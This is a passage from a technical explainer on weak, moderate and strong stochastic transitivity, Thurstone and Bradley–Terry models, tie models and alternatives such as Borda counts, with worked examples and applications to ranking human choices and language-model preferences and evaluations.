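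Chooser F has the threshold pattern from earlier sections, in which the kayak (y) ties with both the horse (x) and the parrot (z), but the horse always beats the parrot. F fails even weak stochastic transitivity. Ryan (2016), in *Representation of Binary Choice Probabilities. Part I*, explains that if we say x is at least as good as y whenever P(x,y) is at least 1/2, this condition is the transitivity of weak preference, which F's pattern violates.

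The moderate condition is much more restrictive than the weak one when there are many items. *Moderate Utility*, by He and Natenzon, counts how many ways of ordering the choice probabilities by size each condition allows. With three items, the weak condition allows six orders, the moderate condition four and the strong condition two. With five items, the moderate condition allows fewer than one in 17 of the orders the weak condition allows.

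### What an even split implies about third items

Under weak stochastic transitivity, if x and y each beat the other half the time, then any third item that beats x more than half the time also beats y more than half the time. But it may beat x 51% of the time and y 99% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity rules this out, because P(x,y) = 1/2 then implies P(x,z) = P(y,z) for every z.

1. Suppose P(y,z) is at least 1/2. Applying the strong condition to x, y and z in that order gives P(x,z) ≥ P(y,z). So P(x,z) is also at least 1/2, and applying the condition to y, x and z gives P(y,z) ≥ P(x,z). The two probabilities are therefore equal.
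2. Suppose P(y,z) is below 1/2, so P(z,y) is above 1/2. Applying the condition to z, y and x gives P(z,x) ≥ P(z,y), and applying it to z, x and y gives P(z,y) ≥ P(z,x). Again the two are equal, and so are P(x,z) and P(y,z).

This is a probabilistic version of substitutability. By itself, it is much weaker than strong stochastic transitivity, because any chooser who never splits exactly evenly, such as chooser C, satisfies it automatically.

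Davidson and Marschak (1959) showed that strong stochastic transitivity is equivalent to weak substitutability, which requires that if P(x,y) ≥ 1/2, then P(x,z) ≥ P(y,z) for every z. An item that wins at least half the time against another must do at least as well against everything else as the other one does. Ryan gives a version of the proof. To derive strong stochastic transitivity, suppose that P(x,y) and P(y,z) are both at least 1/2. Weak substitutability then gives P(x,z) ≥ P(y,z) from the first probability and P(y,x) ≥ P(z,x) from the second. The latter is the same as P(x,z) ≥ P(x,y), so P(x,z) is at least the larger of P(x,y) and P(y,z).

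Tversky and Russo (1969) proved that a stricter condition is equivalent to simple scalability. The condition is that, for every z, P(x,y) ≥ 1/2 exactly when P(x,z) ≥ P(y,z). A chooser is simply scalable if every item has a single score and P(x,y) depends only on the scores of x and y, always rising with x's score and falling with y's.

Ryan adapts an example from Luce and Suppes to show that one of the two conditions can hold without the other. If P(x,y), P(y,z) and P(x,z) are all 2/3, strong stochastic transitivity holds. But y and z each beat x a third of the time, even though y beats z two thirds of the time. Tversky and Russo's condition rules this out, so no simply scalable model can produce these probabilities.

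The Bradley–Terry model is simply scalable, so a researcher who fits it assumes that any two items that split evenly against each other also win equally often against every third item, whatever scores the fit produces.

In practice, researchers never know that a choice probability is exactly 1/2, and strong stochastic transitivity implies little about pairs that are only close to even. If P(x,y) is 0.51 and P(y,z) is 0.60, the strong condition allows P(x,z) to be anything from 0.60 to 1. Under Bradley–Terry, the odds multiply, so P(x,z) must be about 0.61. Treating nearly tied items as nearly interchangeable therefore requires a more specific model than strong stochastic transitivity.

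### Rectangles, lotteries and frogs

Similar items are often easier to compare than dissimilar ones, so choices can violate strong stochastic transitivity. He and Natenzon describe an example that Luce and Suppes attributed to the statistician L. J. Savage. A child can't decide between a bicycle and a pony. The shopkeeper brings out a second bicycle, identical to the first except for small improvements such as a bell. The child immediately prefers it to the first bicycle but still can't decide between it and the pony.

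If the child splits evenly between the first bicycle and the pony, and always picks the bicycle with the bell over the first bicycle, strong stochastic transitivity requires the child to always pick the bicycle with the bell over the pony. Adding a bell would then turn an even split into a certain choice. The moderate condition only requires the child to pick the bicycle with the bell over the pony at least half of the time.

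Tversky and Russo tested this idea in an experiment with inmates of a Michigan prison, who saw pairs of rectangles and had to pick the one with the larger area. Two of the three rectangles for which He and Natenzon report results had the same area but different shapes, and participants picked each one half the time when comparing the two. The third was slightly larger and similar in shape to one of them. Participants picked it 85% of the time over the similarly shaped rectangle, but only 67% of the time over the other. Under strong stochastic transitivity, these two rates should have been equal.

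This result is especially informative because the task has a right answer. In Savage's example, by contrast, the child may be undecided about how to weigh the pleasure of riding a pony against that of riding a bicycle. The two equal rectangles are equal on the only scale that matters for the task, but one is easier to distinguish from the larger rectangle. So an even split between two items can correctly reflect equality without showing that they will have the same win rate against a third. The ordinal version of substitutability does hold, because both rectangles lose most of their comparisons with the larger one.

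Similar violations occur in other kinds of choices. Soltani, De Martino and Camerer (2012) gave 21 Caltech students a safer and a riskier lottery, adjusted for each student so that the two were about equally attractive. The students chose a third lottery, better than the safer one in every respect, in 95% of its comparisons with the safer lottery but only 78% of those with the riskier one. Lea and Ryan (2015) studied female túngara frogs, which choose mates by their calls. The females chose male B over male A in 63% of trials and A over C in 84%, but B over C in only 69%.

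He and Natenzon point out that the rectangles, lotteries and frogs all satisfy moderate stochastic transitivity. They also cite a 1992 review by Mellers and colleagues, which found that choices often satisfy the weak and moderate conditions but frequently violate the strong one.

### When some items are more variable than others

The Thurstone model allows such violations if each item has its own variance. Suppose x, y and z have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 3, 0.1 and 0.1. The formula then gives:

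- P(x,y) = Φ(1 / √9.01) ≈ 0.63
- P(y,z) = Φ(1 / √0.02) ≈ 1
- P(x,z) = Φ(2 / √9.01) ≈ 0.75

Strong stochastic transitivity would require P(x,z) to be almost 1. It is only 0.75 because x varies so much that it often falls below z, even though its mean is 2 points higher. The moderate condition still holds, since it requires only 0.63.

If the mean of x drops to 1, the same as that of y, then x and y each win half of their comparisons with each other, but x beats z only 63% of the time, while y almost always beats z. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al.) allows for this difference because it fits a Thurstone model with a separate variance for each outcome. In that model, two outcomes with equal mean utilities must both win more than half of their comparisons with any outcome that has a lower mean, but they can win at very different rates. The model therefore assumes ordinal substitutability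 but not the probabilistic version.

However large the differences in variance, the model always satisfies moderate stochastic transitivity. To see why, write d(x,y) for the denominator in the formula, √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)). These denominators behave like distances, in that going from x to z directly is never longer than going through y:

d(x,z) ≤ d(x,y) + d(y,z).

Suppose μ(x) ≥ μ(y) ≥ μ(z), and let r be the smaller of the ratios (μ(x) − μ(y)) / d(x,y) and (μ(y) − μ(z)) / d(y,z). Then μ(x) − μ(z) is at least r × (d(x,y) + d(y,z)), which is at least r × d(x,z). The ratio for x and z is therefore at least r. Since Φ increases with the ratio, P(x,z) is at least the smaller of P(x,y) and P(y,z).

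The proof uses only two facts about the Thurstone formula: the denominators behave like distances, and Φ is increasing. Halff (1976) proposed a more general formula with these two properties, the moderate utility model:

P(x,y) = F( (u(x) − u(y)) / d(x,y) ).

Here u is a utility function, d measures how different two items are, and F is an increasing function with F(−t) = 1 − F(t). The same difference in utility produces a more reliable choice when the items are similar. If F is the normal distribution function, the rectangle results imply that the larger rectangle differed about 2.4 times as much from the one with a different shape as from the one with a similar shape.

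He and Natenzon also prove the converse, that any moderately transitive choice probabilities on a finite list fit the moderate utility model for some u, d and F. Their version of moderate transitivity is slightly stricter than the one above, because it requires that P(x,z) exceed the smaller of P(x,y) and P(y,z) unless all three probabilities are equal. They note that no finite amount of data can distinguish the two versions.

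In the moderate utility model, two items that each win half of their comparisons with each other always have the same utility, but their win rates against third items may differ. *Random Choice and Differentiation* (He and Natenzon, 2023) develops this idea for options with measurable attributes, such as cars. When two options have equal utility, the one more similar to a worse third option beats that third option more often. The paper divides the difference between two options into a quality part and a variety part, and uses the variety part to measure how difficult the trade-off is.

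A Thurstone model with a separate variance for each item captures only some of these effects, because similarity depends on the pair of items being compared. In Savage's example, the child chooses easily between the two bicycles, so both need small variances. The child hesitates between each bicycle and the pony, so the pony needs a large one. If the shopkeeper then offers a second pony with a slightly better saddle, it will need a large variance too. The model therefore predicts that the child will hesitate between the ponies, although the second is plainly better.

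Allowing the draws to be correlated solves this problem. If the child's enthusiasm for ponies varies from moment to moment, the utilities of both ponies rise and fall together, and the difference between them stays almost constant. He and Natenzon show that this version is also a moderate utility model. Mazeika and colleagues assume independent draws, so their model can't represent a pair of outcomes that are hard to value individually but easy to compare with each other.

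### How transitive rankings produce a cycle

Even a clear violation of weak stochastic transitivity doesn't prove that a chooser has intransitive preferences. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober's *Transitivity of Preferences* illustrates this with Jim, a doctoral student who meets his adviser three times a week and offers her a choice of two places each time. She picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two thirds of the time.

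The adviser is simply choosing the nearer place, but she teaches in a different building each day. Her rankings are as follows.

| Day | Nearest | Second | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Alumni centre | Library | Coffee shop |
| Wednesday | Library | Coffee shop | Alumni centre |
| Friday | Coffee shop | Alumni centre | Library |

Each ranking is transitive, but the alumni centre is nearer than the library on two of the three days, the library is nearer than the coffee shop on two, and the coffee shop is nearer than the alumni centre on two. These are chooser E's probabilities. The same thing can happen in an election, which is known as the Condorcet paradox. Three voters with these rankings produce a cycle under majority rule, although none of them has cyclic preferences.

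The triangle inequality is a better test for a mixture of rankings like this one. Suppose we score each of "x above y", "y above z" and "x above z" as 1 if it is true in a transitive ranking and 0 if it is false. The first score plus the second minus the third is never more than 1, because if the first two statements are true, the third must be too. Choice probabilities are averages of these scores over the rankings, so the probability of choosing x over y, plus that of y over z, minus that of x over z, is also never more than 1. Chooser D passes weak stochastic transitivity but fails the triangle inequality, so D can't be drawing a transitive ranking for each choice.

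Regenwetter and colleagues note that the triangle inequalities are also sufficient for lists of up to five items: if choice probabilities satisfy them, some mixture of strict rankings produces those probabilities. On a longer list, such as one of 50 outcomes, a respondent may satisfy every triangle inequality and still have choice probabilities that no mixture of rankings can produce.

Passing the test doesn't prove that preferences are transitive, even with three items. Suppose a chooser has a fixed cyclic preference but gives the wrong answer a third of the time. It has exactly the same choice probabilities as Jim's adviser. Another chooser might switch at random between a cycle and its reverse. Every choice probability is then 1/2, which satisfies all four conditions.

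Data beyond the choice probabilities can sometimes settle the matter. If Jim asked his adviser about all three pairs on the same Monday, her answers would never form a cycle, because her ranking doesn't change during the day. The chooser with a fixed cycle and independent errors would give a cycle in a third of such sets of answers. But asking all three questions together doesn't help if a chooser draws a new ranking for every answer.

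### The dispute over human choices

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, designed an experiment to produce cycles. It used five gambles, from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00. Each gamble paid 25 cents less than the one before it but had a slightly higher chance of winning. Cards showed the chances as sectors of a disc, without numbers, so small differences were hard to judge. Tversky expected some people to ignore these small differences and choose the higher payoff when the gambles were neighbours, but to choose the better chance when they were far apart.

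This rule is called a lexicographic semiorder. Unlike Luce's coffee drinker, Tversky's chooser uses a second attribute, the payoff, to decide between gambles whose chances of winning are too close to settle the choice. The ties then become strict preferences, which can form a cycle.

Eighteen Harvard students took a preliminary test, and the eight who showed signs of the predicted pattern made 20 choices for each pair of gambles over five weeks. One student chose the gamble with the higher payoff at least 75% of the time in every neighbouring pair, but chose the gamble with the best chance of winning over the one with the highest payoff 85% of the time. Six of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity, and Tversky found the violation statistically significant for five. When he explained transitivity to the participants, they were almost certain their preferences satisfied it.

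Iverson and Falmagne (1985) found an error in the statistical test. With the correct test, only one participant's violation was significant. More accurate methods have since raised the number to three, according to *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024).

Regenwetter and colleagues tested Tversky's data for the triangle inequality instead. Six of the eight participants violated it in their observed choices, but the violation was clearly significant for only one and borderline for another. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 18 students, without preselecting them, and added two more sets of gambles. Only two of the 54 resulting data sets significantly violated the triangle inequality, about as many as expected by chance at the 5% level, and both came from the same student. The researchers concluded that there is little evidence of intransitive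 preferences.

Counting cycles would have led to very different conclusions about these students. Some had more than 50 cyclic triples across their 20 rounds of choices but still fitted a mixture of rankings well, while the two data sets that significantly violated the inequalities had 29 and 46. A count of cycles is also very sensitive to which pair is out of order. Regenwetter and colleagues give the example of someone who ranks 102 items from 0 (worst) to 101 (best). If this person makes one exception and prefers item 0 to item 2, there is one three-item cycle. If the exception is instead to prefer item 0 to item 101, there are 100 three-item cycles.

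The evidence for mixtures is weaker than the small number of significant violations suggests, because a test can fail to reject a wrong model. To check for this, Regenwetter and colleagues simulated choosers with 1,000 sets of probabilities, drawn at random from all those that violate the triangle inequalities, and their test detected 77% of them. But a person who follows Tversky's rule imperfectly may violate the inequalities only slightly, and the test would detect such violations less often.

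Ranyard and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by comparing transitive models directly with two models that can produce cycles. In one, the chooser weighs the difference in payoff against the difference in the chance of winning. In the other, the chooser switches between the two attributes when the difference reaches a threshold. They applied the models to Tversky's data and four replications, including the one by Regenwetter and colleagues.

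The three replications that did not preselect participants for the main test included 77 people. For 19, the best-supported model violated both weak stochastic transitivity and the triangle inequality. For another 12, it violated only weak stochastic transitivity, which a mixture of transitive rankings could explain. None of the 19 came from the replication by Regenwetter and colleagues. The model that weighs both differences usually did better than the threshold model, so ignoring small differences is probably not the main cause of the cycles. All of these studies used gambles that Tversky had designed to produce cycles, so the proportions don't show how common intransitive preferences are in other choices.

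The conclusion about the Harvard student with the 85% preference depends heavily on the statistical method. Regenwetter and colleagues found this student's choices compatible with a mixture of rankings (p = 0.34), meaning that a mixture could have produced them without much bad luck. Ranyard and colleagues found the same choices ten times more probable under a model with no restrictions than under the triangle inequalities, so a mixture explains them poorly compared with the unrestricted model. The size of that model's advantage depends on how plausible one considers different choice probabilities before seeing the data.

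Response times can also help show whether cycles result from noise. People usually take longer over close decisions and make more errors on them. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) argues that cycles resulting from noise should therefore include some slow choices. Every choice was fast in about 54% of the violations of weak stochastic transitivity in one data set, and in 90% of them in another.

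By itself, this doesn't rule out a mixture, because Jim's adviser could choose the nearest place quickly every time. But the researchers also develop a formal method that combines response times with choice rates, and they report many violations that no model of transitive preferences and noise can explain, even if the preferences vary. Their conclusion assumes that faster choices reflect stronger preferences. If that isn't true for these gambles, something else could explain the cycles.

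*Risky decision making* uses a different type of gamble and reaches the opposite conclusion. It starts from the finding that many students prefer gamble C to gamble A.

| Gamble | Prizes and chances |
|---|---|
| A | $96 (90%), $14 (5%), $12 (5%) |
| B | $96 (90%), $12 (10%) |
| C | $96 (85%), $90 (5%), $12 (10%) |

This is a mistake, since A gives at least as good a chance as C of winning any given amount or more. A is easier to compare with B, and B with C, so students might see that A is better than B and B better than C but still prefer C to A, which would be a cycle. The study used a model that separates true preferences from errors and found few, if any, participants whose true preferences were intransitive.

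The same study also found that participants' answers to repeated questions were not independent, which is a problem for the mixture explanation. Regenwetter and colleagues assume independence in their test, and they put unrelated gambles between repetitions to keep participants from remembering their earlier choices. With a language model, a researcher can start a new conversation for every question, so the model's context contains no earlier answers.

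## What must be assumed to derive a ranking

How much a researcher has to assume depends on the claim. Giving a horse a score of 1.3 requires more assumptions than saying that a language model prefers the horse to a kayak. Saying that the horse leads the kayak by twice as much as the kayak leads a parrot requires still more.

| Claim | What it requires |
|---|---|
| The items have an order from best to worst | Completeness and weak stochastic transitivity |
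| Each item has one score, and a single increasing function turns score differences into choice probabilities | Strong stochastic transitivity, which implies substitutability |
| The sizes of score differences can be compared | Strong stochastic transitivity and the right function |

### From an order to the size of a difference

Forced choices make preferences complete by definition. If "x is at least as good as y" means that P(x,y) is at least 1/2, any two items are comparable, because P(x,y) and P(y,x) add up to 1, so they can't both be below 1/2. *Stochastic EU* (Ryan, 2019) calls this relation "complete by construction". The researcher still assumes that every split of the replies expresses a preference or indifference, even for a pair the respondent can't compare.

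Weak stochastic transitivity then yields an order. Tversky called this condition the most general probabilistic version of transitivity, but it applies to the pooled choices, so a respondent who draws one of several transitive rankings at random, like Jim's adviser, may violate it.

To give each item a single score, the researcher also needs a link function, which turns the difference between two scores into a choice probability. Bradley–Terry, for example, describes the 1,225 choice probabilities among fifty items with 49 score differences. According to Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, strong stochastic transitivity holds for a family of such models, including Bradley–Terry and the Thurstone model with equal variances. The Thurstone model in *Utility Engineering* is outside this family because it gives each outcome its own variance, so it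 needs only moderate stochastic transitivity.

Strong stochastic transitivity is necessary for choice probabilities to be an increasing function of score differences, but it isn't sufficient. If P(a,b) is the probability of choosing a over b, then P(a,c) must also be at least P(b,d) whenever P(a,b) is at least P(c,d). This is because if a's score exceeds b's by at least as much as c's exceeds d's, then a's exceeds c's by at least as much as b's exceeds d's. *Binary Choice Probabilities on Mixture Sets* (Ryan, 2015) discusses conditions that Debreu found in 1958 to be sufficient for such scores to exist.

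Which of two differences is larger can depend on the link function. Suppose a respondent prefers v to w in 99% of replies and, in a chain of five other items, prefers each item to the next in 75%. Under the logistic function of Bradley–Terry, v leads w by 4.60 and the four steps of the chain add up to 4.39, so the lead of v over w is larger. Under the normal distribution function, the figures are 2.33 and 2.70, so the chain's total is larger. Comparing the first item in the chain with the last would help to choose between the functions, but the predicted rates of preference for the first item are 98.8% and 99.7%, and 20 replies are too few to distinguish them.

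Near-certain choices cause a related problem. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2025) gives an example with three options, i, j and k, in which k beats j only 2% of the time. If i beats k 98.01% of the time, Bradley–Terry implies that i and j are evenly matched. If i beats k 99.99% of the time, it implies that i beats j 99.5% of the time. (The paper gives 0.96, but its formula yields 0.995.) A respondent who picks i over k 98% of the time will still pick i in all of 20 replies about two thirds of the time, so the researcher often can't tell which prediction is right.

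A researcher can also estimate the link function from the data. Yamasaki (2026), in *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data*, alternates between fitting scores for a given function and fitting the best non-decreasing function for those scores. This search may stop at a solution that is not the best one. The fitted function can also be flat around zero, so that two items with different scores each win half of their comparisons. Yamasaki treats such ties as a sign of insufficient data. But a chooser with a threshold would also produce a flat stretch, and a model that allows one no longer assumes that evenly matched items are interchangeable.

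### What every ranking needs

Some conditions apply whichever claim the researcher makes.

**The comparisons must connect the items.** If a researcher compares jobs only with jobs and disasters only with disasters, they can't rank working as a fry cook against an asteroid strike. A single comparison between a job and a disaster would connect the two groups, but the position of the jobs relative to the disasters would then depend on that one comparison.

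Bradley–Terry scores also require a condition due to Ford (1957), which Hunter (2004) explains in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*. However we divide the items into two groups, each group must win at least one comparison against the other. If the jobs win every comparison with the disasters, raising all the jobs' scores always improves the fit, so no finite scores are best. This can easily happen with a language model that gives the same answer every time. We then know that the jobs rank above the disasters, but not by how much. Horan reaches a similar conclusion for his threshold model, in which utilities are comparable only between items linked by a chain of uncertain choices.

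Researchers can obtain finite scores by penalizing extreme values or, as in *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014), by slightly perturbing the record of wins. The size of the gap between the jobs and the disasters then depends on the penalty or the perturbation.

**The choices must be stable.** The probability of each reply to a given pair should stay the same. Changing the framing of a question can change that probability, as it did for Claude Opus 4.6, so a researcher who used one framing for some pairs and another for the rest would confuse the effect of the framing with a difference between items. The standard analysis also assumes that replies are independent of each other and, according to Fang and colleagues, that the selection of pairs doesn't depend on how strong the items are.

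**An item's value must not depend on what it is compared with.** Suppose a chatbot's answer contains a wrong date, and a judge model detects the error only when the other answer gives the right date. The answer may beat several good answers that don't mention the date, then lose to a mediocre one that gives it correctly. No single quality score for the answer can explain all these results.

Using the scores to predict choices among three or more items requires independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that adding an item doesn't change the odds between the others. Suppose a child choosing between a pony and a bicycle picks each half the time, and the shopkeeper then adds an identical bicycle. All three items have equal scores, so the predicted chance of picking the pony falls to a third, but the child will still pick it half the time. Pairwise comparisons can't reveal this error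 because they never offer three items at once.

### A Bradley–Terry fit step by step

Suppose a researcher compares three items ten times per pair. Items a and b split 5–5, a beats c 9–1, and b beats c 6–4. If we treat these shares as the true probabilities, they satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, with a and b tied for first and c last. But they violate strong stochastic transitivity. Since b wins half of its comparisons with a, and a wins 90% against c, strong stochastic transitivity requires b to win at least 90% against c, but b wins only 60%.

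The researcher can still fit Bradley–Terry scores. In a procedure that Hunter describes, each item starts with a strength γ of 1, where γ stands for e^θ. Each round replaces the strength of every item x with

W(x) / Σ [ N(x,y) / (γ(x) + γ(y)) ].

W(x) is the number of comparisons x has won, N(x,y) is the number between x and y, and the sum runs over all of x's opponents. Item a has 14 wins, so its first new strength is 14 / (10/2 + 10/2) = 1.4. Item b, with 11 wins, gets 1.1, and c, with 5 wins, gets 0.5. Rescaling so that c's strength is 1 gives 2.8, 2.2 and 1. After the second round, the rescaled strengths are about 3.5, 2.5 and 1, and they eventually settle at 3.79, 2.43 and 1. Taking logarithms gives scores of 1.33 for a, 0.89 for b and 0 for c.

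| Pair | Observed share | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| a over b | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| a over c | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| b over c | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The procedure settles when each item's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Items a and b faced the same opponents equally often, so equal scores would give them the same predicted number of wins. But a won three more than b, all of them against c, so the record against c breaks the tie and a gets the higher score.

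We can also see this from the odds. Item a beats c at odds of 9 to 1, and b beats c at odds of 3 to 2. Under Bradley–Terry, the odds of a over b are the first odds divided by the second, which gives 6 to 1, or 86%. The direct comparisons gave 50%. The fitted model gives 61%, a compromise that also misses the other two observed shares.

When every pair is compared equally often, the scores depend only on each item's total wins. Suppose a had instead beaten b 6–4 and c 8–2, and b had beaten c 7–3. The totals would still be 14, 11 and 5, so the scores would be the same. These results agree almost perfectly with the predictions and the original ones don't, but a reader who sees only the scores can't tell which results produced them.

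Breaking the tie can be reasonable. With only ten comparisons per pair, results that deviate this much from Bradley–Terry would occur by chance about 17% of the time. If the 5–5 split is due to chance, the record against c is useful evidence that a is better. With 100 comparisons per pair and the same win rates, the probability would fall to about 0.002%, and chance would no longer be a plausible explanation.

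If the even split between two items is real, a Bradley–Terry fit can wrongly rank one above the other. For example, with equal numbers of comparisons, it would predict that one of Tversky and Russo's two equal rectangles beats the other 57% of the time, because that one lost less often to a third, larger rectangle.

When the formula is wrong, the scores also depend on the method of fitting. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) defines Bradley–Terry scores in a way that still makes sense in this case. It takes the logarithm of the odds for each pair and uses least squares to find the scores whose differences best match these values. In the example, the logarithms are 0 for a over b, 2.20 for a over c and 0.41 for b over c. The best-fitting scores are 1.60 for a, 1.00 for b and 0 for c, which imply that a beats b 65% of the time. If Bradley–Terry were exactly right, the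 two methods would differ only because of noise.

### How the choice of pairs changes the scores

If Bradley–Terry holds, asking about some pairs more often makes the scores more precise but doesn't change what they estimate. If it doesn't, the scores depend on which pairs are asked about and how often. The table keeps the shares from the example and changes only the number of comparisons. Item c always has a score of 0.

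| Comparisons | Score of a | Score of b | Predicted share of a over b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten for each pair | 1.33 | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| None between a and b | 2.20 | 0.41 | 0.86 |
| None between a and c | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| None between b and c | 2.20 | 2.20 | 0.50 |
| 100 between a and b | 1.13 | 1.07 | 0.51 |
| 100 between a and c | 2.01 | 1.26 | 0.68 |
| 100 between b and c | 1.09 | 0.47 | 0.65 |

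Omitting a pair also hides the problem, because Bradley–Terry can fit any two of the three shares perfectly by adjusting two score differences. If the researcher never compares b with c, for example, the fitted model predicts that b beats c 90% of the time, and nothing in the remaining comparisons contradicts it.

The adaptive procedure in *Utility Engineering* favours pairs with similar fitted scores, so these pairs have more weight in the fit than pairs with very different scores. If the formula is wrong, a procedure that sampled pairs evenly could produce different utilities from the same language model. The least-squares definition gives every pair the same weight, however often the researcher asks about it. But it needs an estimate for every pair, and it has to adjust shares of 0 and 1, whose log-odds are infinite.

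Researchers can look for such problems by testing the scores on comparisons they left out of the fit. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) compares the predictions of a Bradley–Terry fit with those of a simpler baseline, the observed shares for each pair. It treats worse held-out predictions from Bradley–Terry as evidence that the model may be wrong. Better predictions from Bradley–Terry are less informative when there are few comparisons per pair, because shares based on ten replies are so noisy that a slightly wrong model can outperform them.

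### Ranking against one fixed baseline

Another method compares every item only with one baseline z and ranks the items by how often they beat it. For 50 items, this takes 49 pairs instead of 1,225. The win rates always produce an order, even if the respondent's preferences are cyclic.

This order agrees with direct comparisons only if P(x,y) is at least 1/2 exactly when P(x,z) is at least P(y,z). Tversky and Russo proved that this condition, called substitutability, is equivalent to simple scalability. A researcher who ranks items by comparing each with a baseline z therefore assumes that two items are equally preferred exactly when they have the same record against z. With one baseline and no other comparisons, the researcher can't check either direction of this assumption.

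In the worked example, a wins 90% of the time against c and b wins 60%, so a ranks clearly above b when c is the baseline. When a is the baseline, b wins 50% of the time against it, so the two are tied.

Ranking items by how often they beat a baseline can also reverse a preference when some items are more variable than others. In the earlier Thurstone example, the highly variable item x wins most of its comparisons with y but beats z less often than y does, so a researcher who uses z as the baseline ranks y above x. This happens even though the preferences contain no cycle and x has a higher mean utility than y.

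Thresholds cause a different error. Suppose the researcher uses A3 as the baseline for the five answers that the judge with a threshold of 1 compared. A5 beats A3, A1 loses to it, and A2 and A4 both tie with it. The researcher would rank A2 and A4 equally, although the judge prefers A4 when it compares them directly. A single baseline can divide items into at most three groups if a consistent judge can only declare a win, a tie or a loss.

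Using several baselines is safer than using one, because a peculiar result against any one of them has less influence. *JP-TL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for translation between Japanese and English, compares each candidate model with a fixed set of anchor models. It combines these results with stored comparisons between the anchors and fits Bradley–Terry scores separately for each candidate, so adding or removing other candidates can't change a candidate's score. But the benchmark ranks candidates without comparing them with each other, so the ranking depends on the assumption that their results against the anchors show which is better.

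### Models with ties

The simplest way to include ties is to count each tie as half a win for each item. Two older models instead give ties their own probability. In both models, the strength of item x is π(x) = e^θ(x).

Rao and Kupper (1967) introduced a parameter κ, which is at least 1:

- P(x beats y) = π(x) / (π(x) + κπ(y))
- P(x and y tie) = (κ² − 1)π(x)π(y) / [(π(x) + κπ(y))(κπ(x) + π(y))]

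The parameter κ represents a threshold. Hunter explains that the formulas describe a judge who estimates the difference between two scores with some error and declares a tie if the estimate is smaller than the logarithm of κ. The 1959 thesis *Some aspects of paired-comparison experiments* had already added such a threshold to the Thurstone model.

Davidson (1970) used a parameter ν, which is greater than 0:

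- P(x beats y) = π(x) / (π(x) + π(y) + ν√(π(x)π(y)))
- P(x and y tie) = ν√(π(x)π(y)) / (π(x) + π(y) + ν√(π(x)π(y)))

*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) explains that Rao and Kupper were thinking of judges who can't detect small differences, while Davidson wanted to preserve Luce's choice axiom. Under that axiom, the odds of winning rather than losing equal the ratio of the two items' strengths.

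With κ = 2 and ν = 1, both models give a win, a loss and a tie a probability of one third each when the two items are equally strong. Their probabilities differ when one item is stronger.

| Ratio of strengths | Model | Stronger item wins | Tie | Weaker item wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 1 | Rao–Kupper | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| 4 to 1 | Davidson | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| 100 to 1 | Rao–Kupper | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
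| 100 to 1 | Davidson | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

Davidson's model predicts more ties between very unequal items, so comparisons with a clear favourite help a researcher choose between the two.

Both models can produce the pattern with the horse, the kayak and the parrot. Suppose the three items have scores of 3, 1.5 and 0, and the logarithm of κ is 2. Under Rao–Kupper, the horse and the kayak tie 59% of the time, and so do the kayak and the parrot, but the horse beats the parrot 73% of the time. The most common verdicts are therefore two ties and a win for the horse. A researcher who fits this model doesn't have to conclude that the three are equally good, as one who puts tied items in the same place would.

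But the models still assume one score per item. Dividing the numerator and denominator of each formula by the strengths shows that every probability depends only on the ratio π(x)/π(y), and so on the difference between the two scores. Two items with equal scores must therefore have the same probabilities of winning, losing and tying against any third item. Fang and colleagues include both models in the family that satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, if a tie counts as half a win for each side.

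Davidson's model often gives the same ranking as the simple method. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* points out that when every pair has the same number of comparisons, the model ranks items as if a win earned two points and a tie one. In that case, the model adds predictions about ties and changes the distances between scores without changing the order.

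*Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) applies both models to language models that answer the same questions. The original data record only whether each answer is right or wrong, so one language model wins if it is right and the other is wrong, and they tie if both are right or both are wrong. There is no judge who might fail to notice a difference. As with draws in chatbot arenas, a tie may depend more on the question than on the language models.

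The two models also fit human votes on Chatbot Arena poorly. In *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) found errors of more than 10% when they used these models to reproduce the frequency of ties. They replaced the single tie parameter with one that varies between pairs and depends on a few numbers for each chatbot, which reduced the errors in fitting ties by two orders of magnitude. The improvement suggests that a common threshold is wrong for these data, which agrees with Tang and colleagues' finding that the gap in ratings hardly predicts draws. The basic version of the new model still gives each chatbot a single quality score.

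### Alternatives that assume less

A researcher can report each item's Borda count, which is its average win rate against all the other items on a stated list. In the worked example, the counts are 70% for a, 55% for b and 25% for c. The researcher doesn't have to assume transitivity, because the claim is only about average performance against the other items on the list.

With this method, the order of two items can depend on which other items are on the list. Suppose the researcher adds an item d, which a beats 30% of the time and b beats 90% of the time. Item a's average falls to 57% and b's rises to 67%, so b moves ahead of a although none of the original choices has changed. Fang and colleagues also note that the method ignores indirect comparisons. If some pairs are missing, an item that happened to face weak opponents will look better than it is.

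A researcher could leave some pairs unranked, ranking x above y only if x wins more than half of their comparisons and does at least as well as y against each of the other items. Rankings under this rule are always transitive. If x ranks above y and y above z, then y beats z more than half of the time and x does at least as well against z as y does, so x beats z more than half of the time. Against any other item, x does at least as well as y, which does at least as well as z. In the worked example, a and b both rank above c, but they are not ranked relative to each other.

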